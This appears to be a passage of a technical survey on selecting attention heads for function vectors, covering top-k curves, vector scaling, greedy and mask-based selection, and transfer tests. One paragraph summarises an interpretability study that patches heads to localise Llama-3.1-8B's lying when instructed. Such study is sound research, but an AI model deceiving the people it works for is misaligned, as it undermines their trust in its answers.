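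The distribution of scores gives a rough upper limit on how many heads are worth keeping. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) reports that most heads have an AIE near zero and that the few with a measurable effect form a long tail of high scores. Sampling noise largely determines the order of the heads near zero, so increasing $k$ past the last head with a clearly positive score is much like adding heads at random.

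### Adding heads from the top of the ranking

*Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* reports one of the more detailed tests of $k$, using OpenFlamingo-4B and Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, which take both images and text. Each artificial image has a reference object near the centre, four objects above, below, left and right of it, and a sixth object farther away. Given the name of the reference object, the model must name the object in a certain relation to it, such as the one above.

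The researchers ranked the heads separately for each relation, built function vectors from the top 1 to 50, and added each vector to prompts without examples. For all four relations, accuracy rose quickly with the first few heads, peaked at 6 to 12 heads (6 to 14 elsewhere in the paper), and then gradually declined. They attribute this pattern to a few heads carrying the relation and lower-ranked heads adding activity unrelated to it.

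The rise and decline may be real, but the exact peak is uncertain because both models have low accuracy on this task. On the artificial images, OpenFlamingo's accuracy is 4.8% without examples and 9.7% with four, while Qwen3-VL's rises from 19.5% to 26.8%. On images of objects held out from the earlier steps, function vectors reached 11% with OpenFlamingo and 23.3% with Qwen3-VL. If each point on the curve comes from 1,000 test images, an accuracy of 11% has a standard error of one percentage point, so the difference between six heads and twelve could easily be noise.

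Researchers can also increase $k$ while patching the heads in place, which measures the joint effect of the set at each size. Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Representations in Motion* to study lying in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They told the model either to answer truthfully or to lie about whether statements were true. They replaced heads' outputs in the honest runs with the same heads' average outputs from the lying runs, and measured how much this changed the logits of the answers "True" and "False".

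When they patched one head at a time, only a handful of heads in the middle layers had a large effect. They then patched the top $k$ heads together, for every $k$ from 1 to 30, and a handful were enough to recover most of the effect on the answer. Patching the same number of random heads had almost no effect, and this comparison makes the result much more convincing than the curve for the top heads would be alone. The same method applies to obeying an instruction to lie, but the number of heads may differ because that is a different ability from learning a task from examples.

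Heads ranked after a flat stretch in such a curve can still be useful. In the example with six heads, B adds almost nothing to A, but C, the third head in the ranking, adds far more. A researcher who stopped at B would miss C, so it is worth adding heads well past the first plateau.

### Removing heads from the top of the ranking

Yin and Steinhardt tested the opposite change by removing heads. They removed between 1% and 20% of the heads, which is about 10 to 205 in a model with 1,024. At each percentage, they also removed the same number of induction heads, starting with the strongest, and the same number of random heads. They plot the accuracy losses as curves but don't list the figures.

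Removing the top heads by AIE did more damage than removing induction heads, but the difference shrank as more heads were removed. The difference was greater in larger models, but in the smallest, Pythia 70M, the two kinds of removal had similar effects.

The convergence occurs because the two sets increasingly contain the same heads. Even two unrelated sets that each contain 20% of the heads would share a fifth of their members, and these sets overlap more because heads that score high on one measure tend to score high on the other. Yin and Steinhardt therefore removed heads by AIE again but spared the top 2% of induction heads, and this still caused large losses. When they instead spared the top 2% by AIE, removing induction heads did little harm.

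Keeping the top 2% of heads by AIE was enough for reasonable accuracy even when many induction heads were removed. This supports the view that much of the ability depends on a small share of the heads. Yin and Steinhardt didn't compare 2% with protecting 1% or 4%, so the result doesn't show that 2% is the right share.

They also tested whether the top 2% of heads could restore accuracy on the tasks. For each of 40 tasks, they summed the heads' mean outputs and added the sum a third of the way through the model as it processed shuffled prompts. This recovered most of the accuracy that good examples give in most models, but not in Pythia 2.8B, where 2% is about 20 heads.

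Yin and Steinhardt suggest that the heads of Pythia 2.8B may be too narrow for the size of the model, since each has 80 dimensions, compared with 128 in Pythia 6.9B and Llama 2 7B. I don't find this convincing, because the other two models are about two and a half times as large, so their heads are even narrower relative to the number of parameters, and their function vectors still work. Yin and Steinhardt tried only one $k$ and one layer in this test, and another setting might have worked in Pythia 2.8B.

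### Why adding and removing can favour different numbers

Removing the top heads by AIE lowered accuracy in all 12 models, including the one in which adding their summed outputs failed. These results are compatible because removing heads tests how many the model can lose before it fails on a good prompt, while adding them tests how many are enough to trigger the task on an uninformative prompt.

Suppose $n$ heads carry the task equally well, they are the top $n$ in the ranking, and the model answers correctly whenever at least $m$ of them supply the task. On a prompt where none of them does, adding the top heads works as soon as $k = m$. On an intact prompt, all $n$ supply the task, so the model fails only when fewer than $m$ are left, which happens at $k = n - m + 1$. With ten such heads, the results are:

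| Heads needed ($m$) | Adding works from | Removing causes failure from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $k = 1$ | $k = 10$ |
| 3 | $k = 3$ | $k = 8$ |
| 8 | $k = 8$ | $k = 3$ |
| 10 | $k = 10$ | $k = 1$ |

If any one of ten heads is enough for a task, a function vector needs only one head, but removing heads has no effect until all ten are gone. If all ten are necessary, the function vector needs all ten, and removing any one stops the model from doing the task. In these simple cases, the number of heads the function vector needs and the number that must be removed add up to $n + 1$, where $n$ is the number of heads that carry the task, so measuring both gives an estimate of $n$. Real heads contribute unequally and accuracy changes gradually, so the estimate would be rough.

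In Pythia 2.8B, the task may need many heads at once. Twenty heads might then be too few to restore it, even though losing a few would damage it. The problem could also be summing the heads, or the choice of layer or strength. Adding more heads, and patching the 20 in place, would help distinguish these explanations.

Backup heads also complicate removal curves. They tend to have low AIEs, so the experimenter may remove them long after the heads they can replace. The curve can therefore stay flat at first, even if the top heads matter a great deal, and then fall when $k$ reaches the backups.

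Removing as many as a fifth of a model's heads can damage abilities unrelated to the task, so the resulting loss of accuracy is more useful when compared with the loss from removing the same number of heads at random. The comparison also has to account for top heads in the random set, because a random fifth of 1,024 heads includes about four of the top 20 on average.

A researcher building a function vector should therefore choose $k$ from an adding curve. A removal curve better shows how much the model depends on the selected heads.

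### More heads make a longer vector

Adding curves have a problem of their own when the experimenter sums the heads. The sum of 50 head outputs is usually much longer than the sum of ten, so increasing $k$ also increases the strength of the intervention. If every head's mean output has length $c$ and every pair of means has cosine similarity $\rho$, the length of the sum is

$$\lVert v_k \rVert = c\,\sqrt{k + k(k-1)\rho}$$

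The table gives this length as a multiple of $c$.

| Heads | $\rho = 0$ | $\rho = 0.2$ | $\rho = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 23.2 | 50 |

Going from 10 heads to 50 makes the summed vector about 2.2 times as long if the heads' outputs are unrelated, and about 4.4 times as long if they are only slightly similar. In practice the outputs also differ in length, so a single head with a very long output can change the sum more than several useful heads do.

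If ten heads give a vector that is too short to affect the model, adding more heads can improve accuracy by making the vector longer. If ten heads already give the best length, more heads can push the residual stream too far and lower accuracy, even if the new heads carry the task as well as the old ones. Accuracy would then peak at a $k$ that depends on the length at which the vector works best, and halving the vector's length could move the peak to a larger $k$.

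This could explain at least part of the decline in *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations*, which doesn't mention rescaling. The paper's formula sums the heads' outputs, but another passage describes averaging them. If the researchers averaged them, the vector would instead get shorter as $k$ grows unless the outputs all point in the same direction, so accuracy could fall because the vector becomes too weak. Either way, the decline isn't clear evidence that the lower-ranked heads interfere with the task.

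Rescaling every vector to one common length, such as that of the ten-head vector, removes the growth in length but can also shrink the useful part of the vector. Suppose each of the top ten heads adds 1 unit in the direction that matters for the task, and every head also adds 1 unit in an unrelated direction of its own. The ten-head vector then has 10 useful units and a total length of 10.5. Adding 40 heads that contribute nothing useful leaves the 10 useful units unchanged but increases the length to 12.2. Rescaling this vector to 10.5 reduces the useful units to 8.6. Accuracy might fall for that reason alone, and a slightly higher strength would restore it.

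It is therefore better to try several strengths at every $k$ and compare the best results. If the decline disappears, it came from the strength, but if it remains, the extra heads are probably doing harm that changing the strength can't undo. Da Silva and colleagues varied the strength together with the number of heads, so their experiments are more informative on this point than most.

Patching the heads in place needs no strength setting, because it replaces each head's output with a vector of normal size for that head. Yang, Chan and colleagues used this method for their curve. But a set of heads that works well when patched in place may still fail when summed into one vector, so someone who intends to use a summed vector needs a curve for each method.

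### A procedure for choosing k

The following procedure separates the effects of the number of heads, the strength and the ranking.

1. Divide the words for each task into three groups. Use the first to compute the mean outputs and rank the heads, the second to choose $k$, and the third to measure the final accuracy.
2. Try values of $k$ that roughly double each time, such as 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200, and continue past the first plateau.
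3. At each $k$, patch the whole set in place on corrupted prompts made from the second group of words. This gives the joint effect without any choice of layer or strength.
4. Sum the heads at each $k$ and rescale the sum to a common length. Then try the same range of strengths and layers for every $k$, and record the best accuracy.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with random sets of the same size from the same layers, with their summed vectors rescaled to the same length.
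6. Choose the smallest $k$ whose accuracy is close to the best, and measure its accuracy on the third group of words.

When $k$ is large, a random set drawn from the whole model can include top-ranked heads, which could make the control look better than it should. In GPT-J, 100 random heads would include about two of the top ten on average. Drawing only from heads outside the top $k$ prevents this. But if the top $k$ includes more than half of the heads in a layer, too few remain in that layer for a matched set, and the random set may have to take heads from neighbouring layers.

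For GPT-J, testing eight values of $k$ with eight strengths at five layers on 40 words takes 12,800 runs per task, slightly more than scoring the heads. The runs take little compute if the prompts have no examples. Each random set needs 1,600 runs at a given $k$, so it is reasonable to test several random sets at each of only three or four values of $k$.

"Close to the best" should depend on the noise in the measurements. With 100 test words, an accuracy of 60% has a standard error of about five percentage points, so the highest point on the curve may be highest by luck. Comparing two values of $k$ on the same words is more precise. If their results differ on 10 of the 100 words, the standard error of the difference is about three points. A common statistical rule is to take the simplest option within one standard error of the best, which here means the smallest such $k$.

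Researchers should publish the full curve of accuracy against the number of heads, $k$, for each task and for random heads, because an average over tasks can level off while accuracy on some tasks is still rising, as in the GPT-J test. Comparing selection methods at a single $k$ can also mislead, because the method that does better there may do worse with more heads. If accuracy is about the same from 10 heads to 50, the data don't justify treating the tenth head as part of the mechanism and the eleventh as outside it.

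## Comparing the top-ranked heads with sets chosen together

For any $k$, top-k selection takes heads in order of their individual scores, so it can't skip a duplicate or move up a head that is useful only alongside others. Methods that choose heads together measure the joint effect of whole sets during selection. They need more computation or tuning, and most of the evidence on how much they help comes from tasks other than building function vectors.

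### Greedy selection

Greedy selection builds a set one head at a time, starting with the head that has the largest effect alone. At each later step, the experimenter tries adding each remaining head to the current set, patches all the heads at once, and keeps the addition that gives the largest joint effect. A duplicate of a head already in the set adds little, so this procedure skips it even if it has a large effect alone.

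Choosing $k$ of $N$ heads this way means measuring

$$N + (N-1) + \dots + (N-k+1) = kN - \frac{k(k-1)}{2}$$

sets. For ten of GPT-J's 448 heads, that is 4,435 sets. With 25 corrupted prompts it takes 110,875 runs per task, about ten times as many as the AIE ranking.

Greedy selection is guaranteed to achieve at least $1 - 1/e$, or 63%, of the best possible joint effect for its set size if adding a head never lowers the joint effect and no head contributes more to a set than to a smaller set within it. Attention heads can violate both conditions. Some heads make the right answer less likely, and two heads that work only in combination, like E and F in the six-head example, each contribute more to a set that already contains the other. Greedy selection also never removes a head, even if later ones make it redundant.

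### Learned masks

A learned mask gives every head a weight between 0 and 1, and gradient descent trains all the weights together while the model's own parameters stay fixed. In the version that Yan and colleagues propose, the weight $m_i$ mixes a head's current value $h_i$ with the value $h_i'$ that the experimenter would patch in:

$$\bar h_i = (1-m_i)\,h_i + m_i\,h_i'$$

A weight of 1 patches the head fully, and a weight of 0 leaves it alone. Writing $\ell(m)$ for the joint effect, the training minimises

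$$\frac{1}{1+\ell(m)} + \lambda_1\sum_i m_i + \lambda_2\sum_i m_i(1-m_i)$$

The fraction falls as the effect rises. The $\lambda_1$ term favours small sets. The $\lambda_2$ term is largest when a weight is 0.5, so it favours weights close to 0 or 1, which matters because the final set must either include a head or leave it out.

The sum of the two penalties has slope $\lambda_1 + \lambda_2(1-2m_i)$ with respect to $m_i$, so the penalties push a weight down if it is below $\tfrac12(1+\lambda_1/\lambda_2)$ and up if it is above. With $\lambda_1 = 0.0001$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.001$, this threshold is 0.55. All weights start at 0.5, so a head's weight drifts towards 0 unless the head's effect on the metric raises it above 0.55. Yan and colleagues increase both penalties gradually over 15 passes through the prompts and stop when few enough weights exceed 0.5.

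The number of training steps doesn't depend directly on the number of heads, which makes masks attractive for large models. But each step needs both a forward and a backward pass, and the experimenter must choose a learning rate and the two penalties. Yan and colleagues chose the penalties with a grid search. They also tested an earlier mask method that doesn't directly penalise intermediate weights. Many of its weights stayed near the middle of the range, so rounding them to 0 or 1 changed the intervention considerably.

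Masks can find some pairs of heads that greedy selection misses. If the joint effect of two heads is proportional to $m_1 m_2$, patching either one alone does nothing, but with both mask weights at 0.5, raising either increases the effect. Both methods would miss E and F if the two heads act through the threshold unit. With both weights at 0.5, they supply 0.8 in total, below the threshold of 1, so a small change in either weight has no effect and the gradient is zero.

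### Search by sampling sets

Reinforcement-learning search samples complete sets of heads and tests each set, so no head is only partly patched. Hojel, Bai and colleagues (2024) used it in *Finding Visual Task Vectors*, soon after function vectors appeared, because earlier methods tested interventions one at a time and did not account for how they act together.

Hojel and colleagues studied MAE-VQGAN, an image model that learns a task from one example. Its input is a two-by-two grid with an example picture, the processed version of that picture, a new picture and a blank square, which the model fills in. The tasks were separating an object from its background, brightening dark images, filling in missing regions and adding colour. For each task, they averaged the heads' outputs over many prompts, much as one computes a mean task activation. They then searched for a set of averages that would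 make the model do the task with no example in the grid.

A language model's prediction comes from the last token, but in this model it isn't clear in advance which positions hold the task. Hojel and colleagues therefore let the search choose positions as well as heads, with up to three groups of positions per head. Each candidate, a head at one group of positions, had its own probability of inclusion. Each step drew 32 sets for each of 10 images, ran the model with each set patched in, and shifted the probabilities towards the candidates in the more successful sets. That is 320 runs per step, or 192,000 over 600 steps. The model has 512 heads, so scoring every candidate once on the same 10 images would take at most 15,360 runs.

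Sampling works with any measure of success, including accuracy, which has no useful gradient. But each result measures a whole set of heads, so it takes many samples to tell which of the hundreds of candidate heads helped.

As a baseline, Hojel and colleagues applied Todd and colleagues' scoring method and patched the 25% of activations with the highest causal scores on 10 images. They report that their search found vectors that worked better than the original example, and they describe it as an improvement on testing activations in isolation. The comparison doesn't show how much choosing activations together helped, because the baseline always kept a quarter of the activations, while the search also determined how many to keep. They also used held-out images to select the search's best checkpoint. The comparison would have been fairer if they had used those images to choose the baseline's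 cut-off too.

### Measured interactions between pairs of heads

*Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* gives the most direct comparison of top-k, greedy and trained sets. It tests the logic of top-k selection, but it uses the gender-bias experiment of Vig and colleagues, so it patches attention weights instead of head outputs and doesn't build function vectors.

As before, the effect is the proportional change in the ratio of two continuations' probabilities when the model processes a prompt with "she" using attention weights from the same prompt with "he". An effect of 0.2 means patching in those weights raised the ratio by 20%.

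In GPT2-small, Yan and colleagues measured the interaction $I(i,j)$ of every pair among the 36 heads of three layers. They report large departures from additivity, both for these heads and for pairs of MLP layers. The 630 pairs of heads are about 6% of all head pairs in the model, and the three layers may not be typical of the rest.

A ratio also produces some interaction by itself. If one head raises the ratio by a fraction $a$ and another raises it by $b$ regardless of the first, the joint effect is

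$$(1+a)(1+b) - 1 = a + b + ab$$

For effects of 0.10 and 0.02, the extra term is only 0.002, which is too small to explain large interactions between heads in a small model. It also can't explain negative interactions between two helpful heads.

The same arithmetic matters much more for individual MLP neurons, whose combined effects are very large. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT2-small, a trained set of up to 15% of the neurons had an effect of 2,308, while the top-ranked neurons reached 149. Independent effects on a ratio multiply, which alone would produce the kind of nearly exponential growth with the number of neurons that Yan and colleagues call surprising. The gap between the two selections is still informative because both use the same measure.

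### Results at 10% to 40% of heads

Yan and colleagues compared sets of heads in four sizes on two collections of gender-bias prompts, WinoGender and WinoBias. The table shows the effects on WinoGender for two models and the time each method took. Greedy selection has no result for Llama-3.2-1B because it was too slow.

| Model | Method | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
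| GPT2-medium | Best of 1,000 random sets | 0.138 | 0.153 | 0.165 | 0.173 | 7.2 |
| GPT2-medium | Top-k | 0.191 | 0.201 | 0.203 | 0.205 | 2.8 |
| GPT2-medium | Greedy | 0.208 | 0.224 | 0.232 | 0.237 | 357.3 |
| GPT2-medium | Trained mask | 0.203 | 0.218 | 0.227 | 0.233 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Best of 1,000 random sets | 0.326 | 0.383 | 0.387 | 0.418 | 20.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Top-k | 0.450 | 0.416 | 0.400 | 0.366 | 10.3 |
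| Llama-3.2-1B | Trained mask | 0.366 | 0.444 | 0.477 | 2.449 | 1.9 |

In GPT2-medium, the greedy set beats top-k by 9% at the smallest size and by 16% at the largest. The smallest greedy set (38 heads) also has a larger joint effect than the largest top-k set (153 heads).

The best head in this model has an effect of 0.189 on its own. Adding the next 37 heads in the ranking raises the effect by only 0.002, whereas adding 37 heads by greedy selection raises it by 0.019. Most of the effect comes from one head that every method finds, and top-k selection does badly at choosing which heads to add to it.

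Finding the greedy set took about 130 times as long as the ranking, which agrees with the formula's count of about 47,000 sets to measure instead of 384. The trained mask came close to the greedy result in less time than the ranking took. If the reported time covers only one training run, searching for suitable penalties adds to that time.

#### Llama-3.2-1B

The ranking does much worse in Llama-3.2-1B. The joint effect of the top-ranked heads falls from 0.450 to 0.366 as the set grows from 51 heads to 204, and at the largest size the best of 1,000 random sets has a larger effect. The added heads must lower the effect, either on their own or by counteracting heads already in the set.

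The trained mask also does badly in this model at 10% of heads, where it reaches 0.366, compared with 0.450 for top-k selection. This contradicts Yan and colleagues' claim that their method beats top-k for every model and sparsity level. They acknowledge elsewhere that the training can struggle to reach a set of exactly one head in larger models, and the same difficulty may affect other small sets. This weakness matters for function vectors because they usually need small sets.

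The jump from 0.477 to 2.449 at 40% also needs caution, because WinoGender has only 44 prompts and the proportional change in a ratio has no upper limit. If a single prompt's ratio rose 88-fold while the changes for the others still averaged 0.477, the overall average would be 2.449. On WinoBias, which has 160 prompts, the mask beats top-k in this model at every size, with 0.752 against 0.279 at 10% and 2.747 against 0.415 at 40%.

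#### The size of the loss from ranking

The other six models are five from the GPT-2 family and Qwen3-1.7B. Over both collections of prompts, top-k selection achieves 94% to 99% of the mask's effect at 10% of heads, the smallest set size, and about 88% to 96% at 40%, so the loss is greater for larger sets. Yan and colleagues say that the gap also grows with model size, but the evidence for this is weak in relative terms. On WinoGender at 10% of heads, top-k selection loses about 3% of the mask's effect in DistilGPT2, 6% in GPT2-medium and 3% in GPT2-xl, the largest of the family.

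Even these gaps may overstate the advantage of greedy selection, because the study doesn't describe using separate prompts for the final measurement. Greedy selection picks the heads that work best on the prompts used to choose them, so some of its advantage may not carry over to new prompts. The ranking uses the same prompts but has fewer chances to fit their quirks, because it never compares combinations of heads. WinoBias has a second split of 130 prompts that could have been used to test whether the advantage carries over.

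The methods differ more in which heads they select than in the effects of the selected sets. In GPT2-small, the mask's set has a Jaccard overlap of 0.64 with the greedy set and 0.44 with the top-k set. For sets of 28 heads, a fifth of the model's heads, this means the mask's set shares about 22 heads with the greedy set and about 17 with the top-k set.

Unlike a ranking of heads, a mask can also select from different kinds of components. In LLaMA-13B, on prompts such as "x = 5, y = 2, x + y =", Yan and colleagues used a mask to select from attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and the resulting set of ten contained eight heads and two blocks. When they replaced the blocks with individual neurons, the mask selected almost only neurons, which far outnumber the heads and have a stronger combined effect.

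These results support the suspicion that the heads that rank highest individually are not the best set for building function vectors. They don't show how much worse that set is, because researchers who study function vectors usually keep about 2% of heads, patch outputs instead of attention weights, and want the model to give a particular answer.

### Causal head gating and the AIE

Evidence in favour of the AIE comes from a method that trains weights on all the heads together. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, multiplied each head's output by a gate $G_i$ between 0 and 1. A gate of 0 removes the head and a gate of 1 leaves it unchanged, so this is a removal method that works on intact prompts. With the model frozen, they trained the gates to minimise

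$$-\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x;\, G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_i \sigma^{-1}(G_i)$$

The left-hand sum measures how badly the gated model predicts the correct text $y$ after the prompt $x$. In the right-hand sum, $\sigma^{-1}(G_i)$ is the log-odds of the gate, clipped so that the left-hand sum still dominates. A positive $\lambda$ pushes gates towards 1 and a negative one pushes them towards 0.

The penalty is there because a gate near 1 is ambiguous: the head may be important, or removing it may simply make no difference. Nam and colleagues resolve this by training in three rounds:

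1. Train the gates with $\lambda = 0$ to get a common starting point.
2. From that point, train with a positive $\lambda$. A head whose gate stays low despite the pressure to keep it interferes with the task.
3. From the same starting point, train with a negative $\lambda$. A head whose gate stays high despite the pressure to remove it helps with the task.

A head is irrelevant if its gate goes to 1 under the positive $\lambda$ and to 0 under the negative one. The method needs only prompts and correct continuations, not corrupted prompts, and training takes minutes even for models with billions of parameters.

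#### Agreement on six tasks

To compare the two methods, Nam and colleagues computed indirect effects in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on six of Todd and colleagues' tasks: antonyms, capitalising words, capital cities, English-French translation, past tenses and plurals. They selected the heads that scored more than three standard deviations above the mean and compared their gates with those of the remaining heads. The selected heads had much higher helpfulness scores ($t = 8.52$, $p < 10^{-8}$), as did the heads that Yang and colleagues' method identifies for the ABA and ABB rules.

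This agreement is somewhat informative because the methods are so different. The AIE measures the effect of restoring one head in a corrupted run, while the gates remove many heads from an intact run. A head could score highly by AIE and still be dispensable, but most of these heads seem to be needed, at least in some configurations of the model.

The test is lenient. Nam and colleagues trained the gates ten times per task and used each head's highest score, because different runs keep different heads. In experiments on other tasks with the same model, between 68% and 74% of heads counted as helpful in at least one of ten runs, but far fewer did in all ten: 0.7% on grammar questions, 3% on common-sense questions and 18% on mathematics. A head can therefore get a high maximum score quite easily. The selected heads still stand out from the rest, but the result doesn't show that they belong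 to every good set, or that together they make the best one.

Nam and colleagues conclude that selecting heads by mediation score rarely includes irrelevant ones but misses many helpful ones. If so, the AIE is better for finding candidates than for choosing the final set, and the list of candidates should be fairly long.

The variation between runs also affects how to interpret any jointly chosen set. If a model has several small sets of heads that can each do the task, two searches can find different sets that are both correct. A head that helps in one set may also interfere in another.

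#### Training gates to separate two abilities

Gates that are trained jointly can be optimized for goals that no score for a single head directly measures. Nam and colleagues trained gates to preserve a model's performance on tasks given by instructions while destroying its performance on the same tasks given by examples. They also trained gates to do the reverse. They trained on five tasks and tested on the sixth.

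On the sixth task, accuracy fell to zero for the form that the gates had learned to suppress. Accuracy with the form they had learned to keep held up well on three of the six tasks for instructions and on four for examples. For plurals, gates trained to keep examples lowered accuracy with examples only from 98% to 92%, while gates trained to keep instructions lowered accuracy with instructions from 98% to 21%. These results fit the small overlap that Davidson and colleagues found between the top heads for instructions and for examples, but they show that on some tasks the two forms depend on shared heads.

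### Screening heads first and then choosing greedily

Two studies from October 2026 reduce the computation needed for greedy selection by first testing heads individually and then searching only among the best. Neither uses the AIE, but a researcher with an AIE ranking would do something similar.

#### Gains from each added head

*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* gives Pythia-410M a sequence of 200 symbols, some B and some C, and has it choose between the words "various" and "successful", neither of which is correct. The target is the shift in the model's preference between the two words when the number of Bs rises from 50 to 150, measured for four orderings of the symbols.

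They narrow the model's 384 heads to 192 using an estimate of each head's direct influence on the two words, then to 48 using single-head interventions. Greedy selection then picks up to 12 of the 48. It measures at most 510 sets, whereas searching all 384 heads would require measuring up to 4,542.

A set's score is the average of its removal and recovery. Removal is the share of the shift that disappears when the heads' outputs are set to zero. Recovery is how closely patching in their mean outputs reproduces the shift. The table shows recovery for sets of increasing size, where 1 is a perfect match.

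| Order of symbols | 1 head | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B first | 0.974 | 0.975 | 0.976 | 0.976 | 0.978 | 0.979 | 0.981 |
| C first | 0.165 | 0.312 | 0.404 | 0.518 | 0.627 | 0.693 | 0.759 |
| Alternating | 0.482 | 0.815 | 0.914 | 0.917 | 0.920 | 0.922 | 0.926 |
| Random | 0.281 | 0.472 | 0.635 | 0.721 | 0.803 | 0.835 | 0.851 |

One head is enough when the Bs come first, and three are enough when the symbols alternate, but when the Cs come first, performance is still improving at twelve heads. No single $k$ works well for all four orderings, even though the model, the symbols and the two answers are the same.

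With the Cs first, the fourth head adds 0.114 to recovery, more than the 0.092 that the third adds, and removal shows the same pattern. This suggests that some heads depend on each other. If no head became more useful as the set grew, a greedy step could never gain more than the one before it, because the greedy method would have chosen the better head earlier.

The experimenters also compared greedy sets with sets of the same size chosen by single-head patching. Each score below is the sum of removal and recovery, so the maximum is 2.

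| Order of symbols | Heads | Greedy | Single-head patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| B first | 1 | 1.880 | 1.865 |
| C first | 12 | 1.414 | 1.285 |
| Alternating | 3 | 1.830 | 1.695 |
| Random | about 7 | 1.689 | 1.520 |

The greedy sets are 8% to 11% better wherever there is more than one head to choose. This advantage may come partly from the difference in objectives, since the ranking uses only recovery in one direction, whereas greedy selection optimises the score used to judge both methods. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the two methods with the same objective and candidates. Also, only the random ordering has varied prompts, so in the other three cases the final test repeats the sequences used for selection.

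A further check covered every subset of some pools of eight heads. Adding a head lowered the score by more than 0.001 in 17% to 31% of cases, so the conditions for the 63% guarantee don't hold. This is presumably partly because the score penalises overshooting, so adding heads does harm once a set already reproduces the whole shift. Greedy selection still came within 0.043 of the best possible score in every pool, on a scale where 1 is perfect. It seems to be a good way to search a short list, but this check can't show whether the screening had already discarded better heads.

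#### Two selections with little overlap

Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, studied five models from the Qwen and Gemma families. Each prompt contains a website's domain name and IP address and asks for one of them. They removed each head in turn and measured how much the log-probability of the right answer fell, then chose heads in two ways:

- For the individual selection, they patched the 50 most damaging heads one at a time, discarded those that mattered as much for unrelated questions, and kept up to 20 with the largest combined effects of removing and restoring.
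- For the greedy selection, they searched the 30 most damaging heads for the set whose joint removal did most harm. They stopped after ten heads, or when a step gained less than 5% of what the initial step had gained.

The two sets shared only three to five heads (a Jaccard overlap of 0.12 to 0.20), but Kadir and colleagues report that removing either set did equal damage. They conclude that the result doesn't depend on the algorithm used to choose the heads.

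The low overlap is less surprising given the sizes of the sets. A set of 20 heads and a set of ten can have an overlap of at most 0.5, and five shared heads would be half of the greedy set. The selections also had different aims, since only the individual selection excluded heads that matter for other questions. If the greedy sets did equal damage with at most half as many heads, that supports choosing heads together.

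The 5% stopping rule gives sensible results on the recovery figures for Pythia-410M. It would keep one head when the Bs come first, three when the symbols alternate, about eight when they are random, and probably all twelve when the Cs come first. The experimenters chose nearly the same sizes using a different rule. As with a ranking, though, stopping at the first weak step can mean stopping too early.

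### A working procedure

The simplest way to combine the two approaches is to shortlist heads by AIE and then choose the final set by its joint effect. For a function vector of about ten heads, this could work as follows.

1. Rank the heads by AIE and keep about 50. Add heads that score well on individual tasks but not on average.
2. Add any heads that matter in a removal test or that a trained mask selects, since the AIE can miss heads that work only in combination.
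3. Take new corrupted prompts, and build the set greedily from the shortlist. Continue for several heads after the gains become small.
4. Try removing each selected head and replacing it with each of the others on the shortlist, and keep any change that clearly helps.
5. On a third group of prompts, compare the result with the top-ranked heads, using sets of the same size and the same way of combining them.

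For GPT-J, choosing ten heads from a shortlist of 50 requires measuring 455 sets. With 25 prompts, that takes 11,375 runs per task, about as many as the AIE ranking itself. Testing every replacement once adds 400 sets, or 10,000 runs.

The joint score in the greedy step should match how the heads will be used. If the heads will act at their original locations, the experimenter should patch them there. If their outputs will be summed into one vector, the experimenter can add that vector at the chosen layer and measure the effect, which keeps the search from selecting heads whose outputs work badly at that layer. The vector's length should stay fixed during this search, as when choosing $k$.

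Using separate prompts for selection and testing matters more here than for a simple ranking because each greedy step picks the largest of many noisy measurements. Suppose 40 candidates have no real effect, and the measured gain of each varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.05. With 25 prompts, each average has a standard error of 0.01, and the candidate with the highest average will appear to add about 0.02. This is large compared with GPT-J's highest AIE of 0.053. Using 100 prompts halves the standard error, and testing on fresh prompts removes the selection bias from the final comparison.

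If the jointly chosen set beats the top-ranked heads by less than the noise, the ranking is the better choice, because it is simpler and easier for others to reproduce. If the gain is clear, repeating the selection on other prompts shows whether the gain depends on particular heads. If several different sets have equally large joint effects, any of them can be used to build a function vector, but researchers shouldn't describe any one of them as the place where the model stores the task.

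## Testing whether a selection works on other tasks

Choosing heads separately for every task takes thousands of runs, so researchers often choose one set and reuse it. This works only if the useful heads are much the same from task to task, and from one way of presenting a task to another. Three kinds of test check this:

- A pooled test takes heads with a high average score over many tasks and measures how well they do on each task.
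- An exchange test takes heads chosen on task A and uses them for task B.
- A format test takes heads chosen with one kind of prompt, such as a list of examples, and uses them with another kind, such as an instruction.

When heads selected on task A are tested on task B, the mean task activations should always come from task B. Means from task A would make the model do task A, so we couldn't tell from a failure on task B whether the heads suit task B.

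### The transfer ratio

Borrowed heads can do badly on a task because they are the wrong heads, or because function vectors work poorly on that task whatever the heads. Comparing them with the task's own heads separates the two. Let $a_0$ be the model's accuracy with no intervention, $a_{\text{own}}$ its accuracy with heads chosen on the task itself, and $a_{\text{borrowed}}$ its accuracy with heads chosen elsewhere. The transfer ratio is

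$$R = \frac{a_{\text{borrowed}} - a_0}{a_{\text{own}} - a_0}$$

If the baseline score is 10%, the task's own heads score 70% and the borrowed heads score 40%, the ratio is (40 − 10)/(70 − 10), or 0.5. A ratio of 0 means the borrowed heads have no effect on the score, a ratio of 1 means they do as well as the task's own heads, and a negative ratio means they lower the score. The ratio can exceed 1, for example if the task's own ranking was noisy and picked some of the wrong heads.

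The ratio is unreliable when a task's own heads have little effect. If each accuracy in the example comes from 100 separate queries, the ratio of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.09. If own heads reach only 20% and borrowed heads 15%, the ratio is still 0.5, but its standard error is 0.44. Such tasks are better left out of an average of ratios.

Random heads can also have some effect, because the experimenter takes their mean outputs from the right task. Suppose random heads from the same layers reach 25% in the example. Using 25% as the baseline gives a ratio of 15/45, or 0.33, which means that about a third of the benefit of selecting heads carries over to the other task.

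### Pooled heads on tasks outside the average

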